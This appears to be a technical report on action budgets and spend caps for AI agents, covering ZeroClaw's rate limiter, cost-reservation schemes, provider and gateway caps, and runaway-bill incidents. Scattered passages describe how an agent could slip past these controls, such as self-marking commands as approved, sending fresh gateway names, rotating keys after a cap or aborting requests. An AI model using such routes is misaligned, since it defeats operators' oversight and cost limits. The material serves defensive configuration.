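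ZeroClaw's *Module wrappers*, a documentation page from June 2026, puts the shared budget wrapper outside the path check, so the program records a call before checking its path. This order may be accidental. According to a comment in a test for version 0.6.9, a forbidden path should not count against the budget. The test passes anyway because it checks only that the tool doesn't run, not whether the count changes. An agent that tries 20 forbidden paths in a row would use up its hourly budget without having done anything.

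Shell commands cause the opposite mismatch, because the budget can undercount them. The early 2026 code accepts several commands joined into one request, if each is on the allowed list, and counts the request as one action. An agent at the full level of autonomy can stage, commit and push a change with Git as three actions or as one. A model that combines commands can therefore do much more within the same budget.

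### What a setting of zero means

The user who ran ZeroClaw for an internal team and hit the default limit of 20 actions in normal work wanted to turn the limit off. A limit of 0, which means no limit in many programs, blocked every action in ZeroClaw at the time, because the program recorded each action before checking the limit and the first action brought the count to 1.

The refusal message didn't explain this. With the limit set to 0, the shell tool reported too many actions in the last hour before the agent had taken any. The user proposed turning rate limits off with either a special value of −1 or a separate switch. Allowing −1 would have required a change to the program, because the setting could hold only whole numbers from 0 up.

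ZeroClaw treated 0 differently depending on the setting. In one line of the file it blocked everything, but setting the limit on agent loop turns to 0 restored the default of ten.

In ZeroClaw's June 2026 documentation, an agent with actions per hour set to 0 inherits the global value instead of being frozen. This is more consistent with the other setting, but an operator who copied an old 0 into a new profile to keep an agent frozen could be surprised to see it start acting again under the global allowance.

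In version 0.2.2 of selfware, another agent program, 0 means an unlimited number of operations. Version 0.22.0 of ironclaw, also an agent program, uses a special empty value for unlimited actions per hour, although a nearby setting for model tokens per job uses 0 to mean unlimited. ironclaw's hourly limit covers model calls as well as tool calls, so a limit of 20 allows much less work there than in ZeroClaw.

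Whether a limit of 0 blocks every action or means unlimited matters most when an operator enters it by accident. If it blocks everything, the agent stops working and the operator finds out within minutes, whereas if it means unlimited, the agent keeps working and nobody notices that the limit is gone. An explicit word such as "unlimited" would be better than either. Failing that, blocking is safer, provided the error message mentions the setting.

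Relying on the defaults is risky too. One revision of ZeroClaw's *config reference* lists defaults of 100 actions an hour and 1,000 cents a day, while the February code has 20 actions and 500 cents. Writing the intended limits into the configuration file protects an operator from changes like this.

### What the program does after a refusal

Returning an error is the simplest response. The agent keeps running, and the model can finish the parts of the task that need no further actions or tell the user what remains. ZeroClaw does this, but its two refusal messages state only that the budget is exhausted or that the agent took too many actions in the last hour. Neither gives the time of the next allowed action, so the model has to guess when to retry. Under the rule that records refusals, guessing two minutes instead of three is enough to lock the agent out.

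If the program doesn't record refusals, the next action is allowed when the oldest of the 20 entries turns 60 minutes old. The program could easily calculate this time and include it in the error, which would give the model a reason to stop.

Retries also cost money because the model has to process each refusal and generate another request. At two cents a model call, an agent that retries every five seconds spends $14.40 an hour without performing any actions. It would pass a $5 daily cap in about 21 minutes.

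A queue, like the one in ai-tool-guard's *Guards*, avoids that problem because the model never receives a refusal. This works well for a limit of a few calls a minute but badly for an hourly limit, because a call may have to wait for most of an hour. The February 2026 version of ZeroClaw allowed 20 minutes by default for handling a message from a chat channel, so with a queue the message would often time out before the call could run. The action may also be out of date by the time it runs. For example, the user may have already answered an email by hand when the agent's reply goes out 50 minutes later.

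Some programs pause one kind of tool and leave the rest available. *zeph-core 0.15.2* (Andrei G, 2026) sorts tools into five categories and counts calls per minute in each. The categories are shell commands, the web, memory, tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking agents to outside services), and everything else. When a category goes over its limit, the program trips a circuit breaker that blocks further calls in that category. An agent stuck in a loop of web requests loses access to the web but can still save its notes. With ZeroClaw's single list, the same loop would use up the whole budget.

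Separate counts make the total harder to control. Five categories with a limit of 20 each allow 100 calls. ai-tool-guard counts each tool name separately, so a general limit of 20 allows 200 calls from an agent with ten tools. A model may also switch to another tool for the same task, for instance by downloading a page with a shell command after using up its web calls. To cap the total, an operator needs a limit across all tools in addition to the separate ones.

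The last option is to ask a person. One mode of selfware lets the agent work for hours or days without asking for confirmation. The operator can set a number of operations or hours after which the agent must check in, and someone has to look at the work before it continues.

ZeroClaw asks for human approval based on an action's risk rather than the number of actions taken, but the same mechanism would suit a budget. According to *Autonomy Levels*, a page of its manual, the program sends the request through the channel where the conversation began, such as Telegram or Slack. If nobody answers before the request expires, after 120 seconds by default on most channels, the program treats it as denied. If an exhausted budget triggered such a request, a person could approve more actions within seconds during the day, but at night, when nobody is likely to answer, the effect would be the same as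 refusing outright.

Approval for a budget extension has to come from outside the model. In the early 2026 code, the shell tool accepted an `approved` value in the model's own request, so a model could mark its own command as approved unless another part of the program asked the operator. If budget extensions worked the same way, the budget would not protect against prompt injection.

Approving actions in batches would also make sense. If the program asked about every action after the twentieth, the operator would soon approve them without reading. The program could instead list the last 20 actions and ask whether to allow 20 more. The operator would then have a record to judge, and would be asked at most once every 20 actions.

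## Metering the cost of model calls and keeping it under a cap

Each action uses one unit of an action budget, so a program can count it before the action runs. Model calls vary in price. In the main example below, the first call of a task costs 2 cents and the forty-sixth costs 20, and in practice the exact cost of a call is available only after the answer arrives. To enforce a spend cap, a program needs a way to price each call and a rule for deciding whether to make a call whose exact price isn't yet available.

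### The price of one call

Model providers charge one rate for the tokens in a request and a higher rate for the tokens the model generates. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest providers, also offer prompt caching. The provider keeps text it has already processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. The cost of a call is the number of tokens of each kind times the rate for that kind:

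cost = new input × input rate + cache writes × write rate + cache reads × read rate + output × output rate

In a copy of Anthropic's *Pricing* from November 2026, new input to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens, or $2.50 if the provider also stores it in the cache for five minutes. Cache reads cost $0.10 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. OpenAI's price list of September 27, 2026 has the same prices for GPT-6 Sol, except that cached input costs $0.20. On either model, an uncached call with 10,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents.

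A program can have the right prices and still calculate the wrong cost, because providers report cached tokens differently. According to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI includes cached tokens in the total input it reports. A sample response from Anthropic lists 105 input tokens and 7,123 cache reads, so its input count excludes cached tokens. Suppose a request has 12,000 input tokens, 10,000 of them from the cache. OpenAI would report 12,000 input tokens and 10,000 cached tokens, while Anthropic would report 2,000 and 10,000. A program that adds the two numbers gets the right total for Anthropic but counts 22,000 tokens for OpenAI.

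Some charges don't appear in the basic rates. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States, and double for Opus 5.5's fast mode. A program that ignored fast mode would show $5 for a $10 bill. Both providers also charge one cent per web search, plus the usual rate for the text the search returns.

### How the cost grows over a task

Since each call normally resends the conversation so far, a short formula gives the input for a whole task. If the first call sends *c* tokens and each round adds *d*, call *k* sends *c* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Adding up *n* calls gives:

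total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The starting size *c* covers the instructions, the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The descriptions of Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens to every request. The growth *d* covers the model's last answer and the result of the tool call. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens.

If *c* = 10,000, *d* = 2,000 and input tokens cost $2 per million, then 20 calls send 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens and cost $1.16, ignoring caching and output for now. After 45 calls the total is $4.86. The 46th call sends 100,000 tokens and costs 20 cents, which brings the total to $5.06 and exceeds a $5 daily cap.

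Because the second term grows with the square of *n*, one long conversation costs much more than several short ones. A hundred calls cost $21.80 in a single conversation and $5.80 when split into five conversations of 20 calls each. With ZeroClaw's default of ten turns per message, $5 would pay for 13 messages that each used all ten turns and started a new conversation. If those messages all continued the same conversation, and the program kept the full history, the money would run out during the fifth message.

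One large document can affect the cost of a task more than the number of calls does. Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper takes up about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens one after the first call of a 20-call task, each of the other 19 calls resends it. That raises the cost of the task by $4.75, from $1.16 to $5.91.

### What caching and output change

Caching suits agents well because each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Ideally, each call writes only its new tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it. Over 20 calls, the agent in the example writes 48,000 tokens and reads 532,000. If each answer makes up 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each round adds, then at Sonnet 5.5's prices the cache writes cost 12 cents, the reads 5 cents and the output 10 cents. The total is 27 cents, compared with $1.26 without caching.

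The table applies the same pattern to four models at the prices of late 2026.

| Model | 20 calls, no caching | 20 calls, cached | Call that passes $5, no caching | Call that passes $5, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.26 | $0.27 | 45th | 177th |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.26 | $0.33 | 45th | 132nd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.52 | $0.55 | 31st | 113th |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.30 | $1.63 | 18th | 48th |

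The same $5 cap can therefore stop an agent after 17 calls or let it make 176, depending on the model and whether caching works.

Caching saves money only if the agent makes its next call before the cache expires. In a 100,000-token conversation, input for a Sonnet 5.5 call costs about 1.5 cents when the earlier text is in the cache. If more than five minutes have passed since the last call, the provider has to store all 100,000 tokens again, which costs 25 cents. An agent that uses up its 20 actions and then waits most of an hour pays this higher price when it resumes. An agent that makes one call every six minutes pays it every time, which is 25% more for input than it would pay without caching. A one-hour cache is also available, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price.

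Some prices also jump when a conversation gets long. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a request has more than 100,000 input tokens, and tokens read from the cache count toward that threshold. In the example without caching, the 46th call sends exactly 100,000 tokens and costs 1 cent, while the 47th sends 102,000 and costs 5.1 cents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and caching cost twice as much for that model when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-6 Sol has the same threshold, which its 132nd call would just reach. The program therefore has to count a request's tokens before it can choose the right price.

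### Charging after the call

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to keep a running total. Before each call, the program checks that the total is below the cap. After the call, it calculates the cost from the usage the provider reported and adds it to the total. Docker's agent program similarly checks its limits between turns.

In the first example, the total is $4.86 before the 46th call, so the program makes the call and finishes at $5.06. The overshoot, the amount by which actual spending exceeds the cap, is 6 cents. If the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is always less than the cost of the last call.

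If several calls run at once, they can all pass the check before any of them adds its cost to the total. Suppose at most *m* calls are in flight at a time, and the dearest costs *p*. When the program admits the last call, the recorded total is still below the cap. At most *m* calls, including that one, are missing from the total, so:

overshoot < m × p

If ten conversations of 100,000 tokens each have a 20-cent call in progress at the same time, spending could exceed a $5 daily cap by almost $2. OpenAI allows GPT-6 Astra up to 128,000 output tokens in one answer. An answer that long would cost at least $6.40, so a single call could exceed the cap even if the agent had spent nothing before it.

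AWS recommends enforcing budgets with checks before each call instead of alerts afterwards. A check that counts only past spending still admits the call that breaks the cap. An operator can prevent this by stopping earlier. If calls run one at a time and none can cost more than 30 cents, stopping at $4.70 keeps the total below $5. For one agent on a mid-priced model, the check is probably good enough even without this margin, since few operators will mind going 6 cents over. Omitting the margin is a poor choice when many calls run at once or a single call can cost a large part of the cap.

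### Reserving before the call

A reservation is an upper estimate of a call's cost that the program sets aside before the call and corrects afterwards. A program that uses reservations takes these steps:

1. It counts or estimates the input tokens and chooses the maximum number of output tokens it will allow.
2. It prices both at the highest rate that could apply. With caching on, that is usually the cache-write rate, since the earlier text may have expired.
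3. It adds this estimate to the money already spent and to the reservations for calls still in flight. If the sum is above the cap, it refuses the call.
4. Otherwise it records the reservation and sends the request with the output limit from step 1.
5. When the answer arrives, it replaces the reservation with the real cost.

As with the action counter, one lock has to cover both the check and the recording of the reservation.

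The guarantee holds for any number of calls in flight because spending plus open reservations stays at or below the cap. Step 3 rejects any new reservation that would take this sum over the cap, and step 5 can only lower the sum, as long as the real cost is never higher than the reservation.

In the version of the task with 500-token answers and no caching, the agent has spent $4.88 after 44 calls. The next call would send 98,000 tokens. If the program allows up to 8,000 output tokens per call, it would have to reserve 19.6 cents for input and 8 cents for output. Less than 12 cents is left, so it refuses the call. A program that counted the cost of each call only after making it would have made this one and finished at about $5.09.

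A refusal may be temporary if other calls are still running, because they may cost less than the amounts reserved for them and free enough money when they finish. If no other calls are running, waiting doesn't help until the cap resets. The program could shorten the conversation or switch to a cheaper model. Lowering the output limit wouldn't be enough here, because the input alone costs more than the remaining money.

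High estimates make the program stop too early. If the program reserved five times the real cost of each call, the agent in the example would stop after 40 calls with 88 cents unspent. Much more of the budget goes unused when calls run in parallel. Five agents each making a 20-cent call at the same time would reserve the entire $5 for $1 of work, and a sixth would have to wait.

### When the outcome is unknown

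Sometimes the program sends a request and never gets an answer, because the connection drops or the program crashes. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have processed it in full and charged for it. The program then has to decide what to do with the reservation.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents. The system writes each reservation to permanent storage before it sends the request, so the reservation survives a crash. If the system can establish that the request never went out, it releases the reservation. If it gets a usage report, it charges the reported amount. If it can't tell what happened and has no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. It doesn't treat a timeout or a missing response as evidence that the call didn't run, and it doesn't resend such a call automatically after a restart.

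If the 98,000-token request from the example timed out and the program released its 27.6-cent reservation, the provider could still charge about 20 cents. Ten such charges would leave about $2 of spending out of the total. Counting the full reservation as spent protects the cap, but it can also stop an agent that has cost its operator nothing. During an outage, 18 timeouts would use up almost the whole $5, even if the provider billed for none of them. The operator could correct the total later from the provider's billing records.

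Agent libOS reserves model tokens, not money, and it treats a call and its automatic retries as one. Zhang warns that its counters therefore don't match the number of requests sent or the bill. A program with a dollar cap would need to reserve money separately for each retry, because the provider might charge for every attempt.

### Khan's single-agent tests

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested reservations on real model calls. The paper is a preprint from June 2026 in which an independent researcher evaluates his own tool, a library for the programming language Rust. (It also contains a catalog of budget overruns.)

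In the main test, an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 went into a retry loop under a 2-cent cap. Khan ran it 30 times with his library and 30 times with each of five other limits. The library kept every run under the cap, but every run with the other limits went over it.

The result, 0 of 30 against 30 of 30, is less striking than it looks. Three of the five baselines were step limits in the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and step limits don't measure money. The other two were the gateway LiteLLM and a spending check that Khan wrote for the comparison, and both counted a call's cost after the call. Such a limit will nearly always go over a 2-cent cap, and the test counted any overshoot as a failure. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under the worst step limit reached 1,395% of the cap, which is still only about 8 cents.

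The 30 runs in each set are also not independent, because Khan set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and repeated runs were almost identical. He acknowledges that each set may amount to a single observation. Better evidence comes from 160 runs on two models at four temperatures, in which the library never exceeded the cap and never wrongly refused a call.

A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did just as well, with 0 of 30 runs over the cap. So for a single agent, the benefit comes from reserving money before the call, which a programmer can do in any language. With the Rust library, the compiler also rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice, but Khan claims an advantage for this only when agents share a budget, a case he tested separately.

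The estimates have to be high enough, though. Another Python version that reserved money before each call went over the cap on models from two providers because its estimates were too low. An agent can also stay under the cap without doing any work. When Khan set a cap below the estimated cost of one call, the library refused the first call in all 30 runs, so the agent spent nothing.

A small trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, gives a better idea of normal use. Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have covered about five more tasks at the average cost of the completed ones. The library refused them because it was reserving 5.64 times the real cost of a call, slightly more than the amount left.

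### How close the estimates come

The library's default method bases its estimate on the request's size in bytes. Khan's proof relies on a request having no more tokens than bytes. This is a loose bound for ordinary text, which has about four bytes per token if Anthropic's figures for web pages are typical. For Anthropic's models, Khan also uses a safety factor of two. Without a margin, the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on requests with nested tool descriptions. Such errors occur partly because providers can add text after the program sends the request.

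Khan says the default method reserves 4 to 6 times the real cost of a call. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.20 but the median was 2.51, so a minority of very high reservations pulled up the average. An adaptive version of the method lowered the median to 2.11 without slowing the calls. It is hard to tell how much of an improvement that is, because his efficiency figures for the two methods imply a default median of about 3.9 rather than 2.51. The comparison probably used a different set of calls.

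Counting the tokens exactly brought reservations down to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the real cost, but added an average of 939 to 1,749 milliseconds to each call. Over the 46 calls in the first example, the delay would add up to 43 to 80 seconds. This may be acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but would annoy someone waiting for a reply.

Only the input can be counted exactly before a call. The program still has to reserve money for the longest answer it allows, so the ratio of reserved to actual cost can be near 1.0 only if the input makes up most of the cost or the answer comes close to the limit. With a limit of 8,000 output tokens, the first call in the running example reserves 10 cents but costs 2.5, a ratio of 4. By the 44th call the ratio is about 1.4, because the input is much larger. An operator can often save more by lowering the output limit than by counting the input more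 precisely.

### What the guarantee assumes

Khan's proof that spending stays under the cap depends on five assumptions:

- The estimate of the input is never lower than the number of tokens the provider bills.
- The model's output never exceeds the limit in the request.
- The provider reports at least as much usage as it bills.
- Prices stay the same during the session.
- The amounts are small enough for the program's number format.

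The third assumption has failed in practice. Khan cites four reports from users of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, in which usage data were missing or wrong. If a program cancels an answer while the model is still generating it, the final usage data may never arrive. The program would then release too much of the reservation and let the agent spend that money again.

Khan simulated providers that under-reported usage. When the provider reported half the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and the average overshoot was 13.9% of the cap. When it reported a fifth of the real usage, every session went over, by an average of 138% of the cap. At that level of under-reporting, checking the total against billing records after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average overshoot to 22.9%, but the library doesn't include this check.

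A program can avoid relying on usage reports by counting the full amount reserved for each call against the cap, whatever the call actually costs. If each reservation is five times the real cost, a $5 cap would allow about $1 of model use.

Prices can also change while an agent is running. In its September price list, OpenAI guarantees a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol only until November 21, 2026. A program that kept using this price after the promotion ended would reserve too little for every call. It would probably also undercount the real cost, because it would settle the reservation at the same old price.

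### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models work through a problem before they answer, generating text made up of reasoning tokens. The user may never see these tokens, but the provider charges for them as output. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, one call can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and 20,000 reasoning tokens add another 20 cents. A program that reserves money only for the visible answer can therefore go well over its cap.

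Khan excludes reasoning models from his proof, arguing that the output limit doesn't restrict their hidden tokens. This appears outdated for the main current services. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes the limit as a hard cap on reasoning and answer combined, and the thread on OpenAI's forum gives the same rule for OpenAI. If the program reserves enough to cover the full limit, the guarantee should hold for these models too.

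The objection was correct for at least one earlier feature. According to a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, a model that alternated between reasoning and tool calls could exceed the output limit and use up to its whole context window, the 200,000 tokens it could handle at once. At Claude Sonnet 4's price of $15 per million output tokens, that could cost close to $3, however low the output limit was.

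The guarantee also fails if a program bases its reservations on the length of past answers instead of the output limit. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 will use it on Sonnet 5, even if the customer changes nothing else. An operator who based reservations on the old model's output would then reserve too little.

Reserving for the full limit is safe but ties up a lot of money. To leave room for reasoning, an operator might allow 32,000 output tokens and set aside 32 cents per call on Sonnet 5.5, before counting any input. A lower limit reduces the reservation, but the model may use all the allowed tokens on reasoning and return no answer, and the operator still pays for them.

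Providers also let customers choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. OpenAI describes lower effort as using fewer tokens, but the setting only tends to reduce usage and doesn't cap it. Khan recommends setting a separate budget for reasoning tokens where the provider offers one. Sonnet 5 no longer accepts such a budget, according to AWS, so operators there can rely on the output limit, which applies to each request separately. On Sonnet 5.5, an agent that makes ten calls with a limit of 32,000 tokens each can still generate $3.20 of output in response to one message.

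## Daily spend caps: resets, warnings and hard stops

A reservation can keep an agent under its cap until the cap resets, after which the agent can spend the same amount again. The total an agent can spend under a $5 daily cap over a night, a weekend or a month therefore depends on when the cap resets and what happens at the limit, because some caps only send a warning.

### When the money comes back

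A $5 daily cap that resets at midnight is a fixed window, so an agent can spend $10 within minutes around the reset. If an agent goes into a loop at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks at it until 09:00 on Monday, the loop lasts 63 hours but spans four calendar days, so it can cost $20, plus a possible overshoot on each day.

This takes the agent only a few minutes a day. In the earlier example without caching, 45 calls cost $4.86, and at five seconds a call they take less than four minutes. After that, the agent gets only refusals until midnight. It spends the next $5 only if something starts it again, such as a scheduled job or a program that keeps retrying. If the first refusal ends the loop, the whole weekend costs about $5.

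A rolling cap limits spending in any 24-hour period. In the weekend example, the agent can spend $5 at 18:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, for a total of $15. But someone who uses up a rolling cap at 18:00 while working late can't use the agent again until 18:00 the next day, whereas a midnight reset would restore access by morning. A rolling cap seems better for an agent that runs unattended, and a midnight reset for one that works alongside a person.

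The time zone of the reset also matters. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, an undated page about a gateway that companies run for their developers, gives the daily reset as midnight UTC, which is 16:00 in California in winter. An agent there with a $5 daily cap could spend $5 by mid-afternoon and another $5 before the end of the same working day.

Docker describes its agent program's budget as lasting for one session, however many messages the user sends, with no time-based reset. A loop that stays in one session all weekend can spend a $5 budget only once, but a scheduled job that opens a new session every hour gets $5 each time, or $120 a day.

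A $5 daily cap allows about $150 of spending a month. An operator who expects heavy use only now and then can add a monthly cap of, say, $60, which covers 12 days at the full daily cap. The monthly cap limits small daily waste that nobody notices. The daily cap is still necessary because without it, a loop could spend the entire $60 in one night and leave the agent without money until the next month.

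### What happens at the limit

A soft cap only triggers a warning, while a hard cap blocks further calls. Operators often set the soft cap below the hard one. In Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, an undated tutorial for a gateway, the operator sets a monthly alert at $300 and a monthly stop at $400 on each engineer's key. At $300, Fastly emails the account's administrators and requests continue. At $400, it blocks the key's requests until the next month unless an administrator raises or removes the limit.

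A warning has to leave someone time to react before spending reaches the cap, so it helps with gradual overspending but comes too late for a fast loop. An engineer who spends $20 each working day takes five days to get from $300 to $400. The tutorial also includes a rate limit of 500 requests a minute, and an agent making 2-cent calls at that rate would spend the same $100 in ten minutes. On a $5 cap, a warning at 80% leaves $1, enough for five 20-cent calls, which take about 25 seconds.

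A refusal stops the spending but can also interrupt a task, for example after the agent has moved half the files in a folder. The error should make clear that retrying is pointless. Anthropic's gateway includes the reset time and a do-not-retry header. OpenAI returns error 429 for both spend caps and throughput limits, with a separate code for spending. ZeroClaw rotates keys on any 429, so an agent with a key from a second OpenAI project could continue there after the first project reaches its cap.

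AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its budget so that it doesn't stop abruptly. With $1 left, 20-cent calls and ten hours until the reset, spreading the money evenly would mean one call every two hours. That gives people plenty of time to notice that the budget is running low, but any pause of more than five minutes lets a five-minute cache expire, which makes the next call much more expensive. Pauses of three or four minutes avoid this.

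The program can also switch to a cheaper model so that the agent can keep working. The cheaper model needs its own cap, because a loop that makes 720 one-cent calls an hour still costs $7.20 an hour. A weaker model may also make more mistakes with the same tools.

Finally, someone can approve more spending. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes how members of a company's account can request a higher limit, which administrators then review. Waiting for approval causes a short delay during office hours, but at night it works much like a refusal. The same is true of requests for more actions.

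### Caps at a gateway

Cloudflare (2026) added spend limits to its AI gateway on June 5, as an open beta for all customers. An operator sets a dollar limit per day, week or month. The window can be rolling or reset at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. The gateway normally refuses requests once spending reaches the limit, but the operator can have it send them to a cheaper model instead. An operator can put a rolling $5 daily cap on an agent without changing the agent program.

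According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the gateway checks every applicable rule before it forwards a request but records the cost only after the request finishes. A burst of parallel calls can therefore exceed the cap. The limits apply only to models that Cloudflare has prices for.

A rule can give each agent its own budget, using a name that the agent program attaches to every request. Cloudflare warns in its announcement that the gateway accepts any name it receives without verifying it. A program that sent a new name with each request would get a new $5 each time. A second rule that covers all traffic, whatever the name, would limit total spending. Cloudflare was also testing budgets tied to a verified login, which solves the problem more directly.

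If Anthropic's gateway can't identify a model, it charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so that no model is free. If a client cuts off an answer before the final usage report arrives, the gateway estimates the output from the text already sent, at about four characters per token. This makes it harder to evade a cap by aborting requests.

The gateway keeps its spending totals in a database. If the database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default, so a database outage removes the cap without stopping the agent. Operators can set the gateway to refuse requests instead, which is better for an unattended agent because a few hours of agent downtime usually do little harm.

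A group cap on this gateway applies to each member separately, so a limit of $100 a day on a group of ten contractors lets them spend $1,000 a day in total.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now offer monthly caps that block requests once reached. Their documentation describes no daily cap and no cap on a single key. The table uses OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google's *Billing*, both undated, and a December 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

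| Provider | Monthly cap a customer can set | At the cap | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | for an organisation or a project | refuses requests if the customer has turned on the hard limit | some, but no figure |
| Anthropic | for an organisation or a workspace | refuses requests | none stated |
| Google | for a project | refuses requests | up to about 10 minutes |

A project or workspace is a subdivision of an account, with its own keys. An operator who wants a separate cap for one agent can give that agent its own project or workspace.

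OpenAI blocks requests at a spend limit only if the customer switches on "Enforce a hard limit", and even then spending can slightly exceed the amount set. The hard limit appears to be fairly new, or at least newly restored. An older thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes project budgets as soft thresholds that never interrupted requests. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reports that a project spent $1,800 on a $1,000 cap. A second user replied that working hard limits had been gone for about a year, but the first insisted that theirs had worked until five days earlier. Nobody has confirmed either account, but an operator can test whether the limit works now by setting a very low one on a test project and seeing whether requests fail.

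Anthropic also caps monthly spending by customer tier, at $500 on the lowest of the three standard tiers, $1,000 on the next and $200,000 on the highest. Customers can set lower limits. A limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including agent sessions that Anthropic hosts, although the organisation's limit does. This is another reason to give an agent its own workspace.

Google has the longest stated delay, at ten minutes. In that time, an agent that makes a 20-cent call every five seconds could go $24 over the cap, almost five times the $5 daily allowance. Google warns that long agent sessions can also go over a project's cap. The customer pays for the excess, according to the announcement of the project caps, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026). The graphs of total cost can be up to 24 hours late, so they are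 no use for catching a loop.

A hard cap can also block requests before spending reaches the limit. In a forum post, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer reports 15 hours of refused requests after spending only ¥9,089. The cause is unclear. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), Google had introduced spend-based rate limits with the same error code by June 23. Those limits may have caused the refusals, but the customer's error message mentioned the monthly cap.

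Because these caps are monthly, an operator who wants to limit an agent to $5 a day has to enforce that limit in the agent program or at a gateway. A provider cap of $60 a month can then serve as a second limit that still applies if the first one fails or someone steals the key.

### ZeroClaw's two cost settings

ZeroClaw has two cost settings, a daily value of 500 cents ($5) in its security policy and a separate cost section that is off by default. The early 2026 policy code copies the 500-cent value from the configuration file but never compares it with spending. An early ZeroClaw security statement, however, lists daily cost caps and protection against runaway model costs. Another part of the program could use the value, so it is unclear whether the $5 limit ever stopped a call. An operator could test the limit by setting the value to 1 cent, leaving the separate cost section off and sending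 a few messages.

Version 0.24.0 of the agent program ironclaw has a setting with the same name. Its code comments describe the limit as enforced, but there is no daily limit unless the operator sets one.

ZeroClaw's cost section records spending, but what happens at the limit depends on the version. According to the February 2026 reference, the program rejected requests at the limit unless the operator had enabled and used an override. According to *Cost tracking*, a manual page covering version 0.8.0 and later, it now logs a warning and lets the request through by default. Operators can instead set it to refuse the request or switch to a cheaper model. Someone who set a $5 limit before upgrading may now get only a warning when they reach it.

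ZeroClaw records calls to a model without a listed price as costing $0 and logs one warning. This can happen even when the operator has entered a price, because some providers report a dated version of the model's name that doesn't match the list. If the operator adds the price later, earlier calls stay at $0, so that day's total remains too low.

To get a hard $5 cap in the newer version, an operator has to set `enabled = true`, `daily_limit_usd = 5.0` and, under enforcement, `mode = "block"`. The operator also has to set a price for each model and restart the program so that it begins tracking costs. The override is off by default and should stay off, especially if the agent can run ZeroClaw's own command from the shell.

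### Bills that no hard cap stopped

Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes in *AI makes mistakes, too* how he left OpenAI's Codex app running on a computer at home while he spent two weeks in Europe. The agent got into a loop and reviewed the same data over and over. Whenever his credit ran low, OpenAI charged him another $5, sometimes more than 20 times a day. He had set no limit on these top-ups, which came to just under $500, and he got no refund.

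In his case, each refill was $5. A $5 daily cap would have held his spending to about $70 over the two weeks. It would also have stopped the agent within hours on the first busy day, and he might have noticed that the agent had stopped.

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in one weekend of coding with Claude, Mint reports. His account topped up in steps of $1,000 without asking him. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their limits, but he had exempted himself, or at least nobody had given him a limit. He called the bill annoying but not a serious problem. A $5 cap would have been far too low because he was using the agent for real work, but a cap of $200 a day would have let him decide whether to continue before he reached $1,000.

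Prepaid credit works as a hard cap as long as nothing refills it. A customer who buys Google's $10 minimum and leaves automatic reloading off can lose about $10, plus whatever the agent spends before Google cuts it off. Customers who turn on automatic reloading can set a monthly maximum for it, but without one, a prepaid account gives no more protection than an ordinary credit card.

Stolen keys have led to much larger bills. In February 2026, someone used a three-person Mexican company's Google key to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The company normally spent $180 a month. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google initially held the company responsible for securing its key.

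At that time, Google's developers could limit the number of requests or receive alerts about spending, but Google didn't introduce project spend caps until March 16, about a month later. The thief spent an average of $28.58 a minute, so a $250 project cap enforced with a ten-minute delay would have limited the loss to roughly $540.

Google's automatic caps would have helped less because they apply to the whole billing account and rise with the customer's payment history. A company that has paid $180 a month for six months has passed the $1,000 needed for the highest tier, where the cap starts at $20,000. Small companies therefore can't assume that Google's cap matches their normal spending.

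Spending can also go unnoticed when somebody else pays the bill. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of credits over several weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR wasn't paying for the credits. An alert would have helped only if somebody had been responsible for reading it.

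### Caps on staff

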